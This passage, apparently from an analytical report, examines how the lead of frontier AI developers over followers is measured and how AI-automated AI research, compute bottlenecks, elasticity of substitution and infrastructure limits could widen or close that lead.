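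Some models also do better on tests than in actual use, because developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one or on tasks that closely imitate a public test. The sign of this is that the model's standing differs between tests. Kimi K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular ranking, which put it only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Tasks for AI agents and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and scaling01 thinks such skills are easy to train for because the tests are so visible. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on their own mix of tests, yet they still prefer Fable for daily work. Tests that a developer chooses are even weaker evidence. None of the 35 results Moonshot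 published for Kimi K3 measured hacking skill or how well the model handles long documents.

When a test saturates, all strong models score near the top, so the measured gap between them vanishes however large the real lead is. Scores on the coding test SWE-bench rose from 60 per cent to nearly 100 in one year. Chinese developers have gained quickly on the Artificial Analysis index since autumn 2025. To check whether saturation explained this, scaling01 stretched the index's scale near its upper end, where each point is harder to win. Their scores still rose faster, so saturation can't be the whole reason.

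The rule for matching models can change the measured lead by months. xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta scored 148.9, just over one point below GPT-5, so Epoch's rule put it 10.3 months behind on 16 June 2026. A score a tenth of a point higher would have put it 8.3 months behind. A lead can also be measured from when the leader first reached the follower's level or from when the leader passed that level. For Qwen3.7-Max on its release day, the first method gives 6.0 months and the second 5.2. Fitting smooth trend lines to the leader's scores and the follower's avoids these jumps but hides real breaks in the trend. This method gave 6.1 months for Kimi K3.

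Epoch also recalculates all its scores as new tests come in, so its estimate of a past lag can change even though the models have not. In the edition that ends in December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 is two points below OpenAI's o3, and China's lag on 1 December is 7.5 months. In the June 2026 edition, the two models are half a point apart, and the lag on that date is at most 5.7 months.

### Is each generation matched in half the time?

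Cloutier and colleagues claim that open models take half as long to catch up in each new generation. They divide recent history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), choose a few tests typical of each, and measure how long open models took to match the era's first closed model. Meta's Llama 3.1 matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 17 months after GPT-3.5 Turbo went on sale to developers. An updated DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, in 8.5 months. In the current era, that of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months.

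The three eras give only two ratios, and both depend on which model the count starts from. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the tests for the third era, and an open model took six months to match GPT-5.2, which is 71 per cent of the second era's 8.5 months rather than half. If the count for the second era starts from the finished o1, which came out three months after the preview, the DeepSeek model arrived after 5.3 months. Compared with six months in the third era, the time then hasn't fallen.

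The ECI allows a test with more cases and without dividing history into eras. The table gives the time from an American model's release to the release of the first Chinese model that scored within a point of it. The GPT-4 row comes from Epoch's older edition, where the Chinese model had to surpass GPT-4.

| American model | First Chinese match | Months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | May 2024 | 14 |
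| o1, December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 update, May 2025 | 5.3 |
| o3, April 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Qwen 3.6 Plus, March 2026 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 6.0 |

The lag fell sharply after GPT-4 and has stayed between five and eight months since. Epoch's lag for open models rose from three months to four. For a current estimate, a steady lag of about six months fits the record better than one that halves with each generation.

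## How AI that does AI research changes a lead

Once AI does a large part of AI research, a developer's speed depends on how good its own AI is. A follower with the same resources speeds up as the leader did, but some months later, so it stays the same number of months behind. The capability gap widens if better AI keeps speeding up progress, and narrows if progress slows. The lead in time changes only if the follower moves through the same stages at a different speed than the leader did.

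### One turn of the loop

Suppose a developer's AI agents find a way to make training more efficient. The developer uses it in its next training run and gets a better model. It then uses copies of that model for research, where they write code faster and run more experiments, so the next improvement should come sooner. But the agents have also used up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement of the same size takes more work. If the better model raises research productivity by 8 per cent and the next improvement takes 5 per cent more work, progress speeds up. If the next improvement takes 12 per cent more work, progress slows down, although it is still faster than it would be without the AI.

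Burtsev writes this condition for a single developer as R = χa/σ, where R is the reproduction number introduced earlier. Capability, *x*, is the logarithm of how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become, so a rise of 0.1 is roughly a 10 per cent saving. The recursive gain *a* is how much one more unit of capability would raise research productivity if none of the gain were lost in development. The operational closure χ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that gain that survives, since AI-written code may fail its tests, wait for a human reviewer or never get into the next model. The hardening rate σ is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. Closure can be high with many people involved, as long as they check and use the AI's work efficiently, and it can be low in a fully autonomous system if most of the system's results fail evaluation.

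If improvements feed back without delay and compute is constant, the speed of progress *v* grows at the rate *v*σ(R − 1). Progress therefore speeds up when R is above 1 and slows when R is below 1. More chips or staff raise *v* but leave R unchanged, so fast progress is not evidence that R is above 1.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached a similar condition from growth economics in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). They compared how fast AI software had been improving with how fast the research effort behind it had been growing, and concluded that software was probably growing faster. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write the equation behind this comparison as d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ. Here *A* is the quality of the software, *E* is the amount of research labour,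 λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, *E* is proportional to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), so growth speeds up as the software improves if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. Setting *x* = ln *A* turns this into Burtsev's model, with σ equal to β and χ*a* equal to λ, so R and *r* are the same number.

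AI does only part of AI research today. For that case, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which AI progress accelerates even if compute and staff stop growing. Three factors must multiply to more than 1: the return to research (λ/β), how much a rise in AI capability adds to research effort, and how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient. In the model of Chan and colleagues, the last two factors multiply to 1 under full automation, so full automation is not enough for acceleration unless λ/β is also above 1. If λ/β were 0.8, a developer with no human researchers would still slow down over time unless it got more compute.

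### What the loop does to the gap

Suppose a follower is *L* months behind the leader and has the same compute and the same feedback. The time lead then stays at *L* months. The capability gap is the progress the leader made over the last *L* months, which is about *L* × *v* if the gap is small, where *v* is the leader's speed. The gap changes in proportion to that speed, and it widens when R is above 1 and narrows when R is below 1.

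Chan and colleagues' central values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. Just before AI takes over the research, a follower six months behind is one and a third doublings behind, and the leader's software is about 2.5 times as good. Seventeen months later the follower is at month 11 of the same path, more than five doublings behind, and the leader's software is nearly 40 times as good. The follower is still six months behind, whereas a speed-up from extra chips for both developers at once would have shortened the time lead.

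Cunningham and colleagues expect that acceleration could turn small differences in technical skill between companies into large differences in capability and power. The calculation above supports this for capability, but the gap may grow in only some kinds of capability. The loop needs only the skills that AI research uses, such as optimising code against a clear measure of success. The leader could pull far ahead in those skills while its lead hardly changes in work that is harder to measure, such as judging which research is worth doing.

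The gap can also stop widening when the easy part of the research runs out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip software that already reaches half the performance the hardware allows, so AI can at most double it. If AI speeds up only one of two necessary processes, the other eventually takes up most of the total effort. The leader then gets only a temporary speedup, and a follower with the same tools gets the same speedup later and recovers much of the lost ground.

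### How the length of a development cycle limits the gap

Before an improvement can speed up further research, the developer has to test it, train a model with it and put that model to work. Burtsev calls this delay τ. However fast the research goes, the gap can't grow faster than the rate (ln R)/τ, or a factor of R per development cycle. If R is 1.5 and the cycle takes six months, the gap takes at least ten months to double, and more chips won't shorten that time unless they also shorten the cycle. With a one-month cycle, the gap could double in under two months.

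Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the same quantity the generation time. Growth towards a vertical asymptote needs infinitely many cycles in a finite time, so the cycle lengths must shrink towards zero quickly enough to fit. Ord thinks this is very unlikely. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but such changes cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research. Improving pre-training (the first and longest stage of training a model) takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades. According to Chan and colleagues, frontier training runs can take three months or more.

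Ord therefore describes an explosion in phases. Growth speeds up while AI shortens the cycle, continues as a fast exponential when the cycle can't get any shorter, and levels off as the possible improvements run out. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, every cycle makes AI 1.5 times better, and the cycle shrinks from six months to one. At first the leader is one cycle ahead, and its AI is 1.5 times as capable as the follower's. Once the cycle takes a month, the leader is six cycles ahead, and its AI is about 11 times as capable. The ratio stays there until the leader starts to run out of possible improvements, and then the follower catches up.

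### Burtsev's four scenarios

Burtsev simulates a single developer on a scale where 0 is today's capability and 1 is the limit of current research methods. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, is at 0.5. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning much better performance on the same tasks, is at 0.8. Research gets harder as capability nears the limit, and χ rises from one half towards 1. Improvements take half a year to feed back. Without any feedback, the developer would reach AGI in 24 years, which Burtsev chose to match expert surveys. Only *a* differs between the scenarios, and the highest value of R in each follows from the model's formula.

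| Scenario | *a* | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the rapid transition, the most extreme scenario, the leader goes from AGI to ASI in 5.4 months, so a follower six months behind on the same path has not yet reached AGI when the leader reaches ASI. This happens in no other scenario. In the transient takeoff, for example, the leader takes 32 months, and the follower has had AGI for more than two years by then. In every scenario, R eventually drops below 1 because research gets harder near the limit, and the gap then closes.

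Weak feedback also shortens the time to AGI. In the weakly supercritical case, that time falls by almost half, even though R is above 1 only between capability levels of about 0.11 and 0.30, well before AGI. The years in the table are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the values of *a* to produce different kinds of path, and no direct measurement supports any of those values.

### When the follower is slower at the same capability

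So far the time lead has stayed fixed because the follower progresses as fast as the leader did at the same capability. Suppose instead that its relative research speed is κ, so that at any given capability it moves at κ times the leader's speed. Let *T* be the time the leader takes to get from the follower's present level to some higher level. The leader passed the follower's present level *L* months ago, so it reaches the higher level *T* − *L* months from now. The follower needs *T*/κ months. The difference is the time lead at that level:

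*L* + *T*(1/κ − 1)

With a lead of six months, *T* = 18 and κ = 0.5, the leader arrives in 12 months and the follower in 36. The lead grows gradually from six months to 24. When the leader arrives, the follower has covered only the ground that took the leader six months, and it is 12 months behind.

| Relative research speed κ | Lead when *T* = 9 months | Lead when *T* = 18 months |
|---|---|---|
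| 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 9 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 24 |
| 0.25 | 33 | 60 |

A faster takeoff adds fewer months to the lead because the follower's disadvantage has less time to accumulate. But AI capability also advances more in each month, so a short takeoff can still leave the follower much further behind in what its AI can do. The table shows that a follower must be considerably faster than the leader to catch up during a takeoff. It has to go 1.5 times as fast to catch up by the end of an 18-month path.

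The most obvious reason for a low κ is that the follower has less compute, which the next section covers. A follower may also have weaker feedback, for example because its engineers reject more of the AI's work or because each development cycle takes longer. In that case the leader's advantage compounds, and κ falls as capability rises. If κ drops steadily from 1 to 0.5 over the leader's 18 months, the six-month lead becomes about 13 months, compared with 24 if κ had been 0.5 from the start. An estimate of κ made today, while AI does only part of the research, may therefore be too high for the end of a takeoff.

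### Estimates of the return to research

Chan and colleagues took their values for λ and β from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which estimates the return to research, *r*, in three areas of AI. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, and any value above 1 means that progress would accelerate after full automation. But the 90 per cent intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and only the last is entirely above 1.

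Several papers give similar figures, partly because they share data. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* says that it and the report by Eth and Davidson both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical paper on the timing of an intelligence explosion, takes the values 1.40 and 1.01 from Chan and colleagues "for illustration only".

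The λ value of 1.40 is also odd. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply their output by 2.6. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, *r* would be just under 1, although refitting the same data with λ set to 1 would probably lower β too.

Chan and colleagues list reasons why the true return could be lower or higher. It could be lower because compute grew quickly throughout the period the data cover, so some of the gains credited to research may have depended on larger training runs. The transformer, for example, the neural-network design behind today's language models, helps much more at large scale than at small scale. The return could be higher because most estimates leave out gains made after pre-training, and because a few much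 better researchers may achieve things that any number of mediocre ones can't. The largest downward correction comes from the compute that experiments need. According to an automatic summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ho and Whitfill find that allowing for it cuts the return by about a factor of three, to below 1.

### Is the loop past the threshold today?

Cunningham and colleagues calculate what their condition requires today, while people still do much of the work. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the return to research 1. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute adds about 6.5 points. The loop therefore reaches the threshold if one more ECI point raises research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so in this model Anthropic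 would be at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

They then estimate the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Staff at Anthropic later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, which puts R at about 0.56. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold to reach the threshold on average over the period. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

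Their result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates range widely. One analysis they cite estimates that efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. With that figure and the same growth in effort, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent a point. A 9 per cent gain is then past the threshold, with R at about 1.2. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

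The 9 per cent is also an average over about a year and a half, but the condition depends on the latest gain. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the gain per point is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues think AI has not reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

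The laboratories' own measures of AI's contribution to their work have risen very fast. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. It also reports that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. When Anthropic compared AI and human decisions about what to try next in a research project, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for 2025 models.

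None of these figures measures R, which depends on how much sooner the next improvement comes. A company can produce far more code without improving its models any faster. If AI did 26 per cent of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The speedup could be larger because people also use AI for the remaining 74 per cent, but the 26 per cent figure doesn't show how much larger. Merged code per engineer at Anthropic rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Even if all of that were extra research productivity and it came from the same 16 ECI points, the gain would be about 14 per cent per point, just under the 15 per cent threshold.

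Evidence from outside the laboratories' own staff is weaker still. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures AI capability, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Such self-reports can be badly wrong, and an influential 2025 experiment found that AI made experienced programmers less productive. AI now often beats people who get 8 to 40 hours on well-defined optimisation tasks, but it does poorly at hard debugging. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

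In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional, AI policy writer Dean Ball considers how much automated research might change the pace of AI progress. He starts from Dario Amodei's estimate that a leading laboratory becomes about four times more efficient each year. With automated researchers, that could become 4.8 times, eight times or, at the extreme, 40 times. Ball thinks the extreme is unlikely because human researchers had probably already found most of the practical gains. At the current rate, a developer six months ahead has twice the follower's algorithmic efficiency. At the three faster rates, the same lead would give it 2.2, 2.8 or 6.3 times the follower's efficiency. In Ball's most pessimistic case, there are no new gains to find, and AI only helps laboratories find the existing ones sooner. The leader would then run out of improvements first, and the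 follower would catch up.

Forecasters also disagree. In August 2025, experts in a METR study gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. Building such a system would not prove that R is above 1, because full automation can still run into diminishing returns.

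Suppose two otherwise equal developers' compute stopped growing. If efficiency tripled each year and R were 0.56, the capability gap between them would shrink by about 4 per cent a month, but if efficiency grew tenfold a year and R were 1.2, it would widen by about 3.5 per cent a month. Outsiders can't narrow this range much without data on how much laboratories spend on running AI for research compared with staff and experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues found no such public data.

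## Inputs that limit how far a leader can pull away

Using AI to do AI research multiplies one input, research labour. A leader with better AI can run far more automated researchers than the follower can, but those researchers still need chips for experiments, data for training and months for each large training run. If these stay scarce, each extra researcher adds less than the one before, and the leader's research speeds up much less than its labour supply grows. How much less depends on how easily labour can replace compute, and the main attempt to measure that gave two opposite answers.

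### Labour, experiments, data and time

Research labour could become very plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, while an AI agent generates about 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours. Once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, those chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers (plausibly 2 million to 200 million), compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ now.

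Some research tasks may still need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that can't fully replace one another. Better technology raises the amount of AI research each chip supplies and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Suppose human-only work makes up a tenth of the original research time and nothing speeds it up. Research can then go at most ten times as fast, however many copies of the AI a developer runs. Cutting the human share to a twentieth raises the limit to 20 times. A leader that only makes its AI more efficient will therefore reach a limit on research speed, which it could raise by building AI that can do more of the tasks.

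Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments took the rest.

Chan and colleagues expect that, on present trends, the stock of internet data will stop expanding fast enough after 2028 to keep AI improving at today's rate. In mathematics and coding, developers have worked around the shortage by having models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. Biology may depend more on slow and costly feedback from the real world, which is another reason a lead may grow unevenly across skills.

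Ten times as many researchers won't make a three-month training run ten times shorter. Developers can keep improving a finished model with further training and better tools, but nobody knows by how much. Training time also slows followers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a rival that understood every innovation in a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own.

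### The elasticity of substitution

Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, written ε here. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use ε per cent more compute per worker. The usual formula for combining two inputs on this assumption is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function:

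*F* = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/ε

*F* is total research effort, *K* is research compute, *L* is research labour, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. The formula raises each input to the power ρ, takes a weighted average, and raises the result to the power 1/ρ. When ε is exactly 1, it becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ). When ε is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When ε is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits the total. When ε is 0, effort equals whichever input is smaller, as with left and right shoes.

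Suppose a leader has ten times the follower's research labour and the same compute, and labour and compute have equal weights (γ = ½). If the elasticity of substitution between them, ε, is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and the leader's research effort is 1/(½ + ½ × 1/10), or about 1.8 times the follower's. Unlimited labour would shrink the second term to zero, so the advantage can never exceed 1/½ = 2. If ε is 1, the advantage is √10, or about 3.2. If ε is 2, it is (½ + ½√10)², or about 4.3.

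| Elasticity | 2 times the labour | 10 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

The elasticity has little effect on how far a leader can pull away while its labour advantage is small, but almost entirely determines it when one side has automated its research and the other hasn't, since their labour might then differ a thousandfold.

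The effect of extra labour also depends on the weights. Equal weights mean that, at the start, 1 per cent more compute raises effort as much as 1 per cent more labour, and there is no particular reason to expect that balance in research. If labour is the scarcer input today and γ, the weight on compute, is 0.1, ten times the labour gives 5.3 times the effort even at an elasticity of 0.5, and adding more labour can raise effort to at most 10 times its starting level. If compute is the scarcer input and γ is 0.9, ten times the labour gives only 1.1 times the effort.

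A limit on research effort also limits the capability gap. Suppose algorithmic efficiency now triples each year and its growth rate is proportional to research effort. A six-month lead then makes the leader's algorithms 1.7 times as efficient as the follower's. If AI labour can at most double the effort, the same lead makes them at most 3 times as efficient. If it can multiply the effort by 32, the ratio would be 43 million, so some other limit would stop the leader first.

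### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. The more strongly a company responds to the change in relative prices, the higher the elasticity. The estimate was 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

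A second version of the model assumes that useful experiments have to grow as frontier models do. A company's research then depends on how many near-frontier experiments it can run, measured as its research compute divided by its training compute. If the price of compute halves while the frontier training run gets ten times larger, a frontier-sized experiment costs five times as much. By this measure, experiments got more expensive faster than researchers did, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them. The estimated elasticity of substitution between experiments and labour fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

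The contradiction survived most of their checks, such as dropping 2024 or using only DeepMind's data, which has the best wage figures. But one check matters more than they suggest. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. A value below 1 suggests that labour and compute are complements, but 0.89 is too close to 1 to be sure. At that value, a tenfold labour advantage would give 2.9 times the effort, and even an unlimited one would give no more than about 300 times.

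The data that matter most to the second estimate are weak. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if it did. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs, partly because it counts as experiments any training that didn't go into a released product. The headcounts also mix researchers with operations and product staff.

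Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings "inconclusive" in a 2026 paper. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. It would be hard to tell a low elasticity from a high one using the survey. With equal weights on labour and compute, doubling the researchers raises effort by 33 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 46 per cent at an elasticity of 2, a difference smaller than the likely error in a manager's guess. Asking about ten or a hundred times the researchers would make the difference larger, but managers have no experience of such increases.

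The elasticity also affects whether research feedback can accelerate progress at all. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an elasticity below 1 rules out a lasting software-only explosion unless ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider fairly implausible. At an elasticity of exactly 1, only labour's share of the return to research counts. If the central estimates of that return, 1.2 to 1.9, describe labour and compute growing together, giving the two inputs equal weight would reduce the estimates to between 0.6 and 0.95, below the threshold of 1.

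### Does compute cap the gap?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts a shortage of compute among the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. The objection depends on whether discoveries made on small models carry over to large ones. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes research at the University of Chicago's XLab that found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. A study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that pre-training algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

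Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version as a formula, *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*. Suppose two developers each have training compute of 10, and the leader's algorithms are at 1,000 while the follower's are at 10. Both have a capability of 100, so the leader's hundredfold advantage in algorithms gives it no extra capability. If both double their compute, the leader's capability rises to 400 and the follower's only to 200. A large lead in algorithms can therefore have no effect on capability until developers get more compute.

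One reply from defenders of a fast takeoff is that researchers can learn about large models from small ones, as they already do when they fit curves to small training runs to predict the results of bigger ones. If experiments at a thousandth of the frontier scale are reliable, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed saving doesn't change whether compute eventually limits progress, so to avoid that limit, the AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small models.

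Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, but Chan and colleagues note that compute remains a bottleneck if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier models. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for a given result lets a developer run twice as many experiments of the old size. But it also makes the frontier model effectively twice as large, so the developer can run no more frontier-sized experiments than before.

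Abundant labour can also reduce the need for experiments. Researchers can design them more carefully, discard weak ideas before testing them, work on methods that need less compute, or find improvements that need no experiments. Cunningham and colleagues add that algorithms may have favoured large scale because developers expected more compute every year and looked for methods that would use it. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for other kinds of improvement. In that case, the historical record would overstate the bottleneck.

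Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, and neither side has a direct measurement, so it is sensible to run the calculation at elasticities of 0.5, 1 and 2. For a leader with ten times the labour, the results differ by a factor of about two and a half, which may not change the conclusion. For larger advantages, they differ so much that a single forecast of the gap would mostly reflect the analyst's choice of elasticity.

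### A ceiling within one method

Even with plenty of every input, progress slows near the limit of current research methods. Burtsev calls this limit *X* and assumes that, at capability *x*, research productivity falls as (1 − *x*/*X*)^β. His scenarios set β to 2, so research is a quarter as productive halfway to the limit as it was at the start, and a hundredth as productive 90 per cent of the way there.

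If two developers share a ceiling *X*, a follower at level *B* can never trail by more than *X* − *B*. In Burtsev's rapid transition, *X* is 1 and superintelligence is at 0.8. A follower six months behind trails by slightly more than 0.3 when the leader reaches superintelligence. Six months later the follower is at 0.8, so the gap is less than 0.2 however far the leader has advanced.

The ceiling applies to one research method, and a new architecture or training method can raise it. Developers with different amounts of compute may have different ceilings. In the formula *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, a developer's capability can't exceed *T*², so a follower with half the leader's training compute levels off at a quarter of the leader's capability. A follower closes in on a leader near its ceiling only if the follower has the compute to use the same methods at the same scale.

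### Chips, power and buildings

A developer may know how to build a system before it has the hardware to run it. Burtsev defines physical headroom as the compute that available infrastructure can support on the day the software would be ready for AGI, divided by the compute that AGI needs. For illustration, he assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and that infrastructure grows by about 28 per cent a year. He applies these figures to his weakly supercritical scenario, in which the software takes 11.8 years to go from AGI to superintelligence.

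With headroom of 8, infrastructure stays ahead of the software throughout. With headroom of 2, it becomes the limit somewhere between AGI and superintelligence. With headroom of 0.75, it delays even AGI. The table shows the delays his formulas give, and how a six-month lead changes if both developers have the same infrastructure and their software keeps improving during the delay.

| Headroom | Delay to AGI | Delay to superintelligence | Lead at AGI | Lead at superintelligence |
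|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | None | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | None | 3.8 years | 6 months | None |
| 0.75 | 1.2 years | 7.7 years | None | None |

In the last row, the leader's software is ready for AGI six months before the follower's, but the hardware isn't ready until 14 months after the leader's software. By then both developers have the software, so they deploy AGI on the same day. A hardware shortage can eliminate a software lead if it affects both sides equally.

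If better software can't make up for less hardware, the difference in hardware determines the lead, which lasts longer when infrastructure grows more slowly. When infrastructure grows by 28 per cent a year, a leader with twice the follower's infrastructure reaches each compute requirement 2.8 years earlier. If infrastructure doubles every seven months, as the world's AI computing capacity has been doing, the same advantage puts the leader only seven months ahead.

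Data-centre construction may slow for reasons unrelated to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also say the economy might not grow fast enough to keep paying for larger investments in AI.

### When the leader holds the scarce input

A shortage of an input can hold the leader back, but it protects the leader if the leader has more of that input than its followers. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and tries to make up for it with ten times the researchers. If compute and researchers have equal weights, the follower's research effort is three times the leader's when the elasticity of substitution between them is 2, and equal to the leader's when it is 1. At 0.5 it is a fifth of the leader's, only slightly more than it would be without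 the extra researchers. A leader that is ahead in AI labour but has only a tenth of its rival's chips would face the same problem.

Once AI does the research, compute supplies labour as well as experiments. A leader with ten times the follower's chips can run ten times as many experiments and, at the same software quality, ten times as many AI researchers. Its research effort is then ten times the follower's at any elasticity, because multiplying both inputs by ten in the formula multiplies effort by ten. If quadrupling effort doubles the pace, as Gan assumes for compute, the follower's research speed is 0.32 times the leader's (κ = 0.32). A six-month lead then grows to about 25 months over a stretch of progress that takes the leader nine months.

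Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. Epoch concluded that such developers probably can't make up the whole difference through innovation, copying or distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs). On innovation, it argues that testing whether an idea works at scale takes compute, and that some of the best ideas help more when training larger models. Richer companies can also afford better researchers. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

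DeepSeek is the main evidence that a developer can stay close to the leader with much less compute. Its R1 model came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests with perhaps a tenth of the training compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess. A shortage of compute pushes a company to find efficient methods, and a risky training run costs less when it is small. But the leader can also use an efficient method once it learns of it, and a tenfold advantage in compute would then remain.

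Epoch AI's weak guess is that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers has not changed much, and that this has kept the capability gap from changing much either. It thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow in the next two or three years because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production, but it is less sure about the longer run. Even if the compute gap stayed fixed, it thinks the capability gap could widen, because the leaders can run more copies of the best AI on their own research.

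## How fast followers copy the leader

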